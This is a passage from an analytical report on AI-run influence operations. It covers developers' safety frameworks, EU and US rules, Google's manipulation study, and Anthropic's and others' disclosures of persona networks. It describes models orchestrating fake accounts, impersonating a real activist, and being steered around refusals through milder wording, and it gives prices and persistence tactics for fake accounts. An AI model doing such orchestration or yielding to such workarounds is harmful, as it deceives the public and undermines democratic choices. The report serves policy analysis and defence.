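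A usage policy places most of its duties on the customer. OpenAI can train a model to refuse manipulative requests before releasing it, but under this arrangement it doesn't have to improve that training or delay the release because of a test result. If a new model could run two thousand personas for months with almost no help, good tests for a Tracked Category should reveal that before release. Under the usage policy, OpenAI might not find out until a customer had done it.

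OpenAI's case for monitoring is reasonable, though it is spread over several documents. Blocking every gray-zone request would inconvenience many ordinary users. Monitoring can also expose more than the misuse of a model. OpenAI traced AI-generated social media posts to the fake Burke Institute, and it learned from the Chinese user's editing requests about a program that relied mostly on other tools. It would have learned none of this if it had blocked the operators.

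These advantages don't make testing unnecessary. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described cyber misuse in almost the same terms, reporting many gray-zone requests and no evidence that its models had given attackers new capabilities. Yet cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, and OpenAI both tests for it and monitors it.

Critics can also point out that the process is slow. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dates the activity in the June report to late 2025 and early 2026, several months before the public heard of it. OpenAI did not give the dates of the bans, so the accounts may have lost access long before the report. But even an earlier ban could come too late to stop an operator trying to influence a vote two weeks away.

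Operators can also switch models. The No Bell user worked with Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and OpenAI connected an operation it had disrupted in 2024 to the one that its rival Anthropic exposed in 2025. This is a serious weakness of bans, but also of a threshold at only one company. If OpenAI withheld a capable model, an operator could use a similar one that a competitor had released.

The objection that OpenAI evaluates its own enforcement is harder to answer. The company decides which activity to investigate, which cases to publish and how to rate their impact. Outsiders cannot count the operations it misses, so a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. It described itself as "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic.

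Some older evidence points to weak enforcement. The Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalized campaign ads for a US election in about five minutes, and concluded that OpenAI apparently did not enforce its rules. The experiment showed that the model would write the ads, but not whether OpenAI would have caught a campaign that made thousands of them.

OpenAI may also have an interest in what it reports. Its June 2026 cases involved opposition to the data centers on which its business depends, and false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data center debate. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on the scale, which counts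 against the idea that it exaggerated the effect, but readers still have to trust its choice of cases. A Tracked Category would not remove this problem, because OpenAI also runs the tests for those categories, but a published threshold would give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

### Gaps in US law

US law does little to fill these gaps. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes a patchwork of rules, none written for AI-run persona networks. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to make binding rules on AI-generated campaign content. Its authority over misrepresentation covers candidates and their agents, but not foreign states or private firms that run personas from abroad. The Justice Department can pursue foreign operations only case by case, under laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents, as it did when it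 disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm in July 2024.

Several states, including California, require automated accounts to disclose that they are automated, but covert operators have every reason to ignore this rule. The future of these laws is also uncertain, because the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. A broader federal statute would have to avoid restricting anonymous political speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

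OpenAI supports two federal bills on AI and elections. One would require voluntary guidelines for election offices. The other would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, so it would not cover posts by a fake ferry captain objecting to a harbor.

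## Where harmful manipulation has returned to frameworks and law

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the European Union published a code that covers the subject under the name harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold of that name to its framework in September. OpenAI now lists the risk too, in a second framework that it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The documents differ greatly in what a developer has to do about the risk.

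### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, a voluntary document prepared by independent experts. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

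The safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Providers must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute has put online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The drafters were particularly concerned about people who don't know they are being influenced or could not reasonably detect it. Residents who mistake three of the harbor consultant's personas for neighbors are in that position, though a single town is hardly a large population.

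The drafters described the risk from harmful manipulation as damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and set no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. They also treated speed and irreversibility as factors that can contribute to a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion requires one or the other.

The list was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. It notes that the four risks ended up close to the traditional concerns of AI safety, and that fundamental rights barely appear outside the entry on manipulation.

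For each of the four risks, a signatory has to do the following before it puts a model on the market:

1. Write scenarios in which the model leads to the harm.
2. Run state-of-the-art tests of the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Define risk tiers and describe the safeguards that each tier would require.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and hold the model back if it isn't.
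5. Report the results and the reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

The signatory must also monitor the model after release and, with some exceptions, give independent evaluators free access to it. The Code therefore requires both testing and the kind of monitoring that OpenAI favors.

The third step comes closest to reversing OpenAI's 2025 decision. Signatories must define measurable tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may use other criteria for risks they identified themselves if tiers aren't suitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot follow the Code and also maintain that manipulation is unsuited to thresholds. Signatories can still choose what their tiers measure. One company might define a tier by a model's ability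 to change a voter's mind in ten minutes, and another by its ability to keep two thousand personas running for a month.

The chapter mentions autonomy only as a possible source of risk, in a long list that also includes long-term planning, tool use and the level of human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this part of the Code closely matches the problems agents raise, including collusion between AI systems. Signatories also accept that they should consider the software others may build around a model. That would be a good reason to test a model inside an agent with its own social media accounts. But the definition of manipulation doesn't mention autonomy, so a company that tested only conversation would probably cover it.

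### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind builds its safety framework around Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced such a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps it in almost the same words. A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not quantify "severe" in deaths or dollars, and the definition does not name the contexts.

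Google marks the level as exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still young, and it warns that the level may change substantially. It still commits to assessing each new frontier model against the level before the model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google also uses an earlier alert threshold, meant to identify models that could reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model does reach the level, Google can release it to the public only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the safeguards have made the risk acceptably low.

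A weakness of that commitment is that Google, when judging the remaining risk, may consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's own release would then add less danger. This is logical for one company, but if every developer did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

The level also determines how well Google should protect the model from theft. Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level of a scale devised by the research organization RAND plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Version 3.1 raised the manipulation, biological and cyber levels to this standard. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends level 4.

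Google gives two reasons for not recommending stricter security for models capable of harmful manipulation. One is the "lower velocity of harm", meaning that the damage from a stolen model would build up slowly. The other is that society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse. Google argues that both weigh against security measures that would slow innovation considerably.

The reasoning is sensible for a rumor that spreads over several years, but less convincing for an election, where the defenses have to work before polling day. Some of the operators OpenAI has exposed had links to governments, which are the attackers level 2+ is least designed to stop. But a government has little reason to steal a model for propaganda if it can download a capable one for free.

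Google's reasoning resembles the criterion of immediate or irremediable harm that OpenAI introduced in 2025. But Google treats slow harm as a reason for moderate security and keeps the threshold, while OpenAI's criterion can exclude a slow harm from the framework.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, praises them for requiring a proportionate response before a risk becomes severe. Google set these levels for biological and similar weapons, and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. None of the influence operations that OpenAI reported in 2026 came close to severe harm, so a lower threshold for manipulation would be the natural place for a warning about operations of that size.

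The manipulation level does not mention autonomy. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that it concerns "direct human-AI interactions". A harbor resident who argues with the fake nursing student is arguably having such an interaction without knowing it. Someone who only reads their exchange and changes his mind is not, though persona networks mostly influence readers like him. A model's ability to decide which account should reply, or to replace an account that a platform has removed, would not count toward the level. Google once had a separate threshold for cyber autonomy, but version 3.1 has only one cyber level, which concerns how much a model helps with high-impact attacks.

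### What Google measured

When Google introduced the level, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published the method and detailed results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* in March 2026. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

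Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read flip cards that favored one side, while the others discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as persuading the participant to support a policy. They told it to use particular manipulative techniques with one group, while for the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

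Participants then marked their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States). In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and donation recipients, and told participants so at the end.

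| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with flip cards | Effect on actions, compared with flip cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Gemini strengthened and reversed more opinions, and instructions to manipulate made no significant difference | More people signed the petition, but there was no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | Gemini strengthened and reversed more opinions, and instructions to manipulate increased only the strengthening | More people staked their bonus, but there was no significant difference in requests for professional advice |
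| Health | Gemini reversed more opinions only when told to manipulate, and without that instruction it strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant difference |

In the policy studies, the researchers also used another language model to count manipulative techniques. Gemini used at least one technique in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning other people. The group exposed to more manipulation did not change its views significantly more. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they had calculated.

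So it is hard to say whether the study measures manipulation at all. Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, whether Gemini used trickery or fair argument. The study is essentially a persuasion test, like those OpenAI ran, but a much better one, because OpenAI asked graders how persuasive a reply seemed, while Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people changed their own opinions and were prepared to give up money.

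A static card is a weak baseline, however, and the results don't show whether Gemini is more persuasive than a human campaigner. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effect in finance may be strong partly because asking questions about an investment makes it easier to understand. Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in the United States may be a poor guide to an operation in Mali.

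The main limitation for influence operations is that Akbulut and colleagues studied only conversations between one person and one model. They did not assess the use of a model as a tool for other kinds of influence campaign, and they acknowledge that their work only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. King writes that Google will next examine how agentic capabilities, as well as audio, video and images, contribute to manipulation. That work could bring orchestration into the assessment for the first time.

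Gemini 3 Pro also has the best-documented rating. Google DeepMind included manipulation in its November 2025 safety report on the model and did not find that it had reached the level. The study gives no cutoff that would explain the rating, such as how many opinions a model must reverse before the change counts as "substantial". Google has released the materials, so outsiders can repeat its experiment, but they would still not know which result should stop a release.

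### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026, is both the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it.

OpenAI adopted the Code's four risks. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation is more explicit than the EU's or Google's because it includes using a model "to conduct influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns". The activity that OpenAI left to its usage policies in 2025 is therefore back in one of its frameworks by name.

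OpenAI then sets out three capability tiers each for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. Several of them depend on autonomy. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's examples for that tier include "self-directed campaign orchestration" and long operations without human intervention. The top weapons tier includes a model that, given the right equipment, can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. The loss-of-control tiers rise with the difficulty of the projects a model can complete and its ability to escape detection.

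OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It writes that its approach "remains exploratory" because the risk area is so new, and that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI states more firmly that many of these risks, including influence operations, "are best addressed" through monitoring after release. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of deciding how to assess manipulation.

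Newness alone doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI published its loss-of-control tiers even though it describes most of them as exploratory too. Google still wrote a level for manipulation, though its caveat is almost identical to OpenAI's, including the warning that the level is subject to further research and may change substantially. The preference for monitoring is a more serious reason, and the cases OpenAI's investigators have uncovered give it some support. But the Code also calls for testing, and OpenAI already combines testing with monitoring for cybersecurity.

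On a plain reading, OpenAI's framework falls short of the Code because it has no manipulation tier and the Code requires at least one. However, the public document is only a summary, and the Code lets companies leave out sensitive material. OpenAI refers to "this risk tier" in the paragraph on manipulation, which could mean that the fuller version contains one, or could just be loose drafting. Loose drafting seems more likely, since the company also says that its whole approach is at an early stage. The AI Office can check, because it is entitled to see the unredacted framework. The Code is voluntary, so OpenAI could also try to satisfy the AI Act by other means.

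OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it reviews its tiers to decide what is acceptable. The published framework has no tier for manipulation, so if a new model could run the consultant's two thousand personas, OpenAI's staff could not use the framework to determine that the model had crossed a threshold.

The new framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers severe harm, "including" the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, since the new framework follows the law and the Preparedness Framework follows OpenAI's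 own judgment.

The new framework's lower threshold for deaths means it could cover a campaign that provoked a riot in which 60 people died, which would be far too small for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would still have to connect the deaths to a single incident and show that the model had contributed materially. That is difficult when the cause is six months of posts by hundreds of accounts, which thousands of people read and some acted on. A stolen election with no deaths or property damage would meet neither set of figures, although OpenAI could still count it because of the word "including".

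### Other developers and California

California's act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, though it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It applies them only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft. The act therefore already depends partly on a model's autonomy, but it does not list influence operations. OpenAI's decision to include manipulation in its California framework reflects the EU Code more than California's requirements.

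Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but judged the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It has since signed the EU Code, which requires a manipulation tier regardless of a company's own policy. Anthropic should find this tier easier to write than most companies would, because it has tested whether its models can run influence campaigns.

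xAI has to define a tier as well, since it signed the safety chapter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation under the company's own framework, next to cybersecurity and weapons. Grok 4.20 has multi-agent capabilities, so a test of how well several copies coordinate would be particularly relevant to it.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes that developers should not accept. The laboratory tested recent models that year and found that none crossed a red line, but it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. A few months earlier, OpenAI had rated its models Medium on persuasion and then removed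 the scale from its safety framework.

The table compares the main documents on the points that matter for an autonomy-based threshold.

| Document | Is the risk named? | What does the developer measure? | Is there a threshold? | Does autonomy appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | Yes, as one of four specified risks | The signatory chooses, but must use state-of-the-art tests | Yes, each signatory must define measurable tiers | As a possible source of risk |
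| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | Yes | Changes in beliefs and behavior after a conversation with the model | Yes, one exploratory level | Not for manipulation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | No | Nothing for this risk | No | As a separate Research Category, and in the cybersecurity threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes, including influence operations | No test before release specified, with a preference for monitoring afterwards | No | In the tiers for the other three risks |
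| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | No | Nothing for this risk | No | For cyberattacks and serious crimes |

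## What an AI-run persona network does and where people remain

AI models now write most of the text in many influence operations, but they have only begun to decide what fake accounts should do. The clearest case of AI making these decisions is one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in April 2025.

### A hundred accounts for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on what would serve the client. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

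A language model has no built-in record of what a persona said last month, so the operator kept structured records of each persona's attributes, past engagement and favorite themes, according to The Hacker News (2025). The records kept the personas consistent on both platforms, and their standard format let the operator update many accounts at once. The operator also set the personas to respond with humor or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

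Anthropic's investigators identified at least four campaigns. The accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place for business and criticized European regulation. They discussed energy security with European audiences and cultural identity with Iranian ones, and they supported Kenyan politicians and Albanian figures. Anthropic thought the messages were typical of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm who was paying for them.

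The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that number measures activity, since liking a stranger's post counts as engagement even if the stranger never notices. None of their content went viral, which isn't clear evidence of failure because the operator wanted long-lasting accounts with moderate views, not viral posts. Neither result shows whether anyone changed their mind.

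Anthropic concluded that users were starting to "semi-autonomously orchestrate" systems with many social media bots. Its announcement did not define the term, but the meaning is clear enough from how the work was divided. Claude made the individual decisions about likes and comments. The operator found the clients, accepted their goals, chose the personas' political views and ran the software that connected Claude to the accounts. The harbor consultant could hand over the daily running of her twenty accounts in the same way, but she would still have to decide to oppose the harbor and keep the accounts working.

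### Eight tasks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table combines these with the 2025 case and other evidence to show what operators have had models do, which may be less than models can do. None of the nine operations used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, for example.

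| Task | What models have done | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims and audiences | Drafted campaign plans and sorted people into target groups | Choose the cause and usually the message |
| Creating personas | Invented characters, kept them consistent and imitated a real person | Decide what the personas are for and which side they take |
| Obtaining accounts | Helped to build software that manages accounts | Buy or register accounts and pay for them |
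| Writing | Produced text in bulk and in many languages | Supply talking points, and in some operations edit and approve |
| Deciding when each account acts | Chosen between liking, sharing, commenting and ignoring | Build the system and set its rules or schedule |
| Replying to real users | Answered comments and held private conversations | Select the targets and give the model its role |
| Surviving detection | Removed signs of machine writing and helped to make new accounts look established | Replace lost accounts and find ways around bans |
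| Measuring results and adapting | Built dashboards of views and likes, and tailored text to each audience | Decide what counts as success and change the strategy |

### Who sets the aims

People chose the cause in all of these operations. In Kenya, a single operator had Claude produce tweets in batches of 50, some praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found that the operator had decided on the core messages before using Claude, which mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites and switched political sides depending on who paid.

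Models contributed more to choosing audiences. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to let users target each of the country's 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty. In three Iranian operations, Claude drafted campaign plans, manuals and target databases, work that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

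People still set the aims, but that is only limited reassurance, because choosing a cause takes very little labor and the labor doesn't grow with the size of the network. The harbor consultant decides only once to oppose the harbor, whether she has twenty accounts or two thousand. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates didn't even have to restate his mission, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. He stored it in a file of instructions that Claude used across hundreds of sessions.

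### Writing, timing and conversation

Models have taken over writing more fully than any other task. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and often had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. An operator may not need a company like Anthropic for this. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines small models that run on ordinary computers, where no developer can monitor or ban the user. It measures "persona fidelity", or how consistently a model expresses the traits of its assigned character.

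People remain as editors in some operations because they want control over the message. Employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor in existing newsrooms. Members of another operation, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK, shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. These files allowed the agent to keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still had to approve the content.

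The MEK case also shows how much better models have become at talking to real people. An operator had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is much harder than posting a comment, because a friend may ask about something the posts don't mention. But the operator chose whom to impersonate and supplied the activist's existing relationships, which an invented persona would have to build from nothing.

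Deciding when each account acts is the hardest task to judge from these reports. An operation in Bangladesh was less advanced than the 2025 case, although Anthropic's description of it as running "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight" suggests the opposite. It needed little human attention because it was simple. One man's program asked Claude for 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts each time. Other software turned the material into videos, and a second program queued them for YouTube on a schedule. Claude made no decisions about timing, and no persona had to respond to anyone. In the 2025 case, Claude had to look at each post and choose what a particular persona should do about it, which is much closer to orchestration.

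In some of Anthropic's cyber cases from the same months, groups of AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke into systems and stole data from several victims at once, working for hours or days with minimal human input. In none of the influence operations did AI do such difficult work so independently. Influence may be harder to automate because a persona gets no clear signal when it convinces a reader, whereas an intruder's agents can usually tell whether they have got into a system. Operators may also have less reason to automate influence fully if staff are cheap. Laboratory tests offer some support for the first explanation. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps.

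Some of the remaining human work is getting around the model's safeguards. Claude refused several requests from the Malaysian platform's operator, including one for a document that it identified as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. A model that wasn't trained to refuse such requests would not need a person to do this.

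### GoLaxy's ambitions and its problems

A leak from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyzes public opinion, shows what a firm in this business hopes to automate. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents. He studied them with the political scientist Brett Benson. Vanderbilt later released the archive, which the two present in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

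GoLaxy's connection to the Chinese state is disputed. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company denies any affiliation with government agencies. Ohlberg (2026) points out in *Outsourcing Influence* that this denial is hard to reconcile with its chairman's other job as deputy director of the academy's computing institute.

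GoLaxy claimed in the documents that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, could aim messages at individual internet users, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2025). Goldstein and Benson told The Record that GoLaxy's method was to collect millions of pieces of social media data, build psychological profiles, and create personas tailored to the people it profiled. The files included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures. Benson found the personas' adaptability "spooky". The Record described the personas as already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

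The campaigns that researchers have attributed to GoLaxy are less futuristic. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* (2025) lists three:

- In 2020 the company reportedly monitored 180,000 accounts on Twitter as part of an effort against critics of Hong Kong's National Security Law.
- In 2022 and 2023 it spread praise for China's Zero Covid policy, using apparently fake Facebook accounts.
- In late 2023 it allegedly gave advice on messages that would weaken Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party.

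Only the second clearly involved fake accounts, and surveillance or advice of the other kinds doesn't require an autonomous persona network.

Ohlberg, who studies the wider Chinese industry for the German Marshall Fund, is also more cautious. She reports that GoLaxy is experimenting with systems that automatically produce and distribute comments, reposts and likes, but that fully autonomous systems seem to be largely in testing. The fake accounts identified in the company's files are at an early stage and don't yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Her assessment is more convincing because it also draws on procurement records and competing firms' products, whereas a company's description of its own technology is weak evidence that the technology works.

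The industry that Ohlberg describes still relies heavily on people. Chinese government offices have long employed commenters to steer discussions at home, and dozens of firms sell software to manage them. One product, "Army Dog", lets administrators assign tasks, distribute talking points and coordinate when and where each comment appears. Another vendor advertises staff monitoring as a main feature. The software helps coordinate the work and people do the posting, roughly the reverse of a consultant who pastes in comments from a chatbot. Language models are especially useful to these firms for campaigns abroad, because few of their staff can write well in foreign languages.

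Abroad, GoLaxy struggled to create fake personas on platforms such as Facebook, and it was short of money. Writing seems to have been much less of a problem. Because Western platforms detect coordinated accounts, the company moved away from bulk automation and made each persona behave like one person with steady habits. This makes the network harder to find, but each new account takes more work.

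### Buying accounts and keeping them

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga tests about once a year how well platforms resist this kind of manipulation. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest experiment, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts on non-political subjects, and paid commercial providers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. The providers delivered more than 37,000 likes and 17,000 comments, using 30,011 fake accounts that the team could identify.

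It cost only €252 in total, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, although they give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two may be an error. In the advertising test, €130 bought 206,234 views and 200 likes, and €121 bought 17,442 comments.

The team checked the fake engagement after four weeks and the accounts behind it after five. The table also includes the average market price of a fake account.

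| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts, up from 13 percent in the 2024 experiment. But removal doesn't always erase an account's effects. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Five weeks would also be too slow for the harbor town if its vote is three weeks away.

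At these prices, the consultant could buy two thousand accounts on X for about €26, but they would be the kind that deliver likes and comments in bulk, and X would probably delete most of them. She would still need accounts that could pass as neighbors for months. The test therefore doesn't show how well platforms would find a careful persona network, which avoids the crude behavior that exposes bulk accounts. Cyabra, a company that contributed its own analysis to the study, found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text and images to blend into existing conversations.

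Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that created accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts it created there, which fits GoLaxy's trouble on Facebook. Yet Facebook removed only 39 percent of the accounts that had delivered fake engagement, so it was better at stopping new accounts than at removing old ones. An operator who can afford to buy established accounts avoids part of Facebook's defense.

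Models help operators keep their accounts, though not always successfully. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and its software made each one look like an ordinary user for a while before putting it to work. LKM disguised its network less carefully. Its supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and many of its at least 250 commenting accounts were created in the same two months. Even when a model varies the wording of every post, the posts can still form a pattern if the software publishes them all at once.

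An account that survives still needs an audience. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because it had stopped several operations before they could build a following. The operations with the widest real reach used state media, including radio and global television. For example, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a local radio station that the Wagner Group had created. The station already had listeners, which orchestration could not have given a new persona on its first day.

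### Measuring and adapting

A human team notices which posts get replies and writes more like them. A model could do this continuously across thousands of accounts if it had reliable information about what worked.

The Malaysian platform shows why that information may be poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, built dashboards that tracked the likes and views the fake accounts generated for each target. The platform also let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify the resulting figures. A system that learned from them would learn partly from its own fake views, and it might become very good at raising the counts without influencing any voters.

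More useful signals, such as replies from real users or votes in a local poll, are scarce and slow to arrive. Some operators also have a reason not to look for them. A firm that sells influence needs to satisfy its client, and a high view count may do that better than an honest estimate of how many people changed their minds.

### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues published their article on malicious AI swarms in *Science* in January 2026. It describes what might happen if one system performed all these tasks together, and attributes the danger to five advances:

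- **Coordination.** One operator could direct thousands of personas, which would adapt to local conditions and synchronize with a central system only from time to time.
- **Infiltration.** Agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to each.
- **Mimicry.** Varied language, realistic pictures and irregular posting times could defeat detectors that look for similar accounts.
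- **Self-improvement.** A swarm could test many versions of a message, measure the response and spread the successful ones.
- **Persistence.** Agents that never tire could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

These would allow a swarm to produce what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus. The operator plants the same view in separate communities, phrased to suit each one, and uses other accounts to like the posts. In the harbor town, anglers on one forum would worry about fish stocks while parents in another group worried about trucks near the school. A resident who belonged to both would see two very different groups turning against the harbor, apparently independently. He might reasonably give their agreement more weight than a hundred posts from one campaign. If he then repeated the view, his friends would hear it from a real person.

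An AI-run persona network works by making its accounts look independent. A crowd's combined judgment can be better than an expert's when its members make up their own minds, because their errors tend to cancel out. When one operator runs twenty accounts, readers count twenty judgments although there is only one. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to fake independence much more convincingly than cruder bots have.

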